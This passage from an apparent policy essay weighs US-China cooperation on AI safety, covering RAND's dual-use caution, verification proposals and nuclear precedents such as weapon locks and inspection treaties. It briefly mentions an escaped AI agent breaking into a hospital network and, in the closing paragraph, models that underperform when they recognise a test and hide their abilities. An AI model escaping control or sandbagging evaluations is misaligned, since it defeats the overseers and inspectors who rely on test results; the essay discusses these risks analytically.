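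Some differences, such as the one in the last row of the table, are about aims. China Media Project argues that the Communist Party's political goals seriously constrain Chinese companies and scientists, and that parts of the Chinese state's approach to AI safety are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. A joint team would therefore need to state which behaviours it was testing. If it adopted a complete "safety" test from a Chinese institution, American researchers could end up helping to measure how well a model censors its users.

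### RAND's case for avoiding technical cooperation

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) supports contact with Chinese safety experts but advises caution about technical work, mainly because many safety techniques have other uses. Developers can train a model on human ratings to support freedom and equality or Communist Party ideology. They can use a test of hacking skills to train a model to hack. Research on the inner workings of models has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would particularly help Chinese developers who cannot buy enough advanced chips.

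RAND also argues that making AI safer could lead people to use it in more dangerous ways, just as better seatbelts and brakes may encourage people to drive faster. If China could make its AI more reliable, it might put AI into more weapons and critical systems. Suppose a system causes an accident in 2% of uses and a new safety technique cuts this to 1%. If the number of uses rises from 100 to 300, expected accidents rise from two to three.

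In non-technical exchanges, experts can discuss how to manage risks, where to set red lines or how to run a safety institute without revealing their most sensitive technical knowledge. The United States might learn more than it shares. When RAND published its commentary in January 2025, all three of China's AI regulations required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still discussing how such a system might work.

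Bucknall and colleagues disagree with RAND less than it may seem. Both regard protocols as relatively safe for joint work, and two of the Bucknall paper's 22 authors work at RAND. They differ mainly over verification, which Bucknall and colleagues consider suitable for joint work even though it is technical.

The objection that joint research could be put to other uses is strongest for unpublished techniques, especially ways to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. It is much weaker for work that Americans would publish anyway, since Chinese laboratories can read it. RAND accepts that skilled Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same things in time, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter. That is a good reason to protect a secret method, but it does not apply to testing a published model together using published methods.

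The argument about seatbelts depends on whether a lack of safety is holding China back from deploying AI. It may not be in consumer products, since Chinese policy strongly encourages companies to adopt AI and half of the leading developers release models without publishing any safety results. If companies are going to deploy their systems anyway, better safeguards would probably reduce accidents. The argument is more persuasive for military systems, because commanders may refuse to use weapons they can't rely on. Joint projects could therefore exclude military uses, though techniques developed for civilian agents might still spread to military systems.

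### The nuclear locks

A country can benefit from helping a rival avoid accidents. In the early 1960s, the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. An accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans, so the United States was safer if Soviet weapons had good locks. Similarly, an American hospital would benefit if a Chinese developer learned how to stop an escaped AI agent from breaking into the hospital's network.

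The transfer was possible partly because the early locks were simple. American experts could explain them without revealing how the weapons worked, and a lock did not make a bomb more powerful. Some AI safety measures, such as a procedure for cutting off an agent's internet access, similarly do not make the AI more capable. But other safety methods are part of the training that makes a model useful, so a developer cannot share them without sharing some of its ability to build better models.

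AI also differs from nuclear weapons in who owns it. The American government controlled its nuclear weapons and could decide what to tell Moscow, but private companies own the leading American models, and universities have published many of the methods. A president could encourage companies to share a safeguard, but might not be able to keep it secret if researchers had already described it. Software is also easier to change than a guarded bomb, especially once a model's weights are public.

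The United States did not share its nuclear weapon locks with every country. American officials worried that Pakistan would keep its weapons at a higher state of readiness if it could control them better. RAND found that a lack of earlier contact between experts made cooperation with Pakistan and China harder, even though conditions otherwise tended to favour it. This is a reason to start modest AI projects now. If a serious AI accident happened next year, American and Chinese researchers who had already compared harmless tests would know whom to contact and how much to trust each other's work.

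Nuclear testing offers a precedent for joint work on verification. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground tests, but it did not take effect until 1990, partly because they disagreed about how to verify compliance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. Bucknall and colleagues credit this work with helping arms control to progress.

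They also discuss the later Open Skies Treaty, which allowed countries to fly over one another's territory with cameras and other sensors of an agreed resolution. The country being observed could inspect the aircraft first. An AI agreement might similarly let inspectors use a device that reports only whether a training run had exceeded a limit. Technical safeguards did not prevent political disputes from weakening the treaty, which the United States left in 2020 and Russia left in 2021.

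Some AI models perform worse when they recognise a test, a problem that does not arise in measuring nuclear explosions. Inspectors can count chips without testing a model, but an agreement that limited dangerous abilities would rely on test results. Researchers would first need a dependable way to detect models that hide what they can do.
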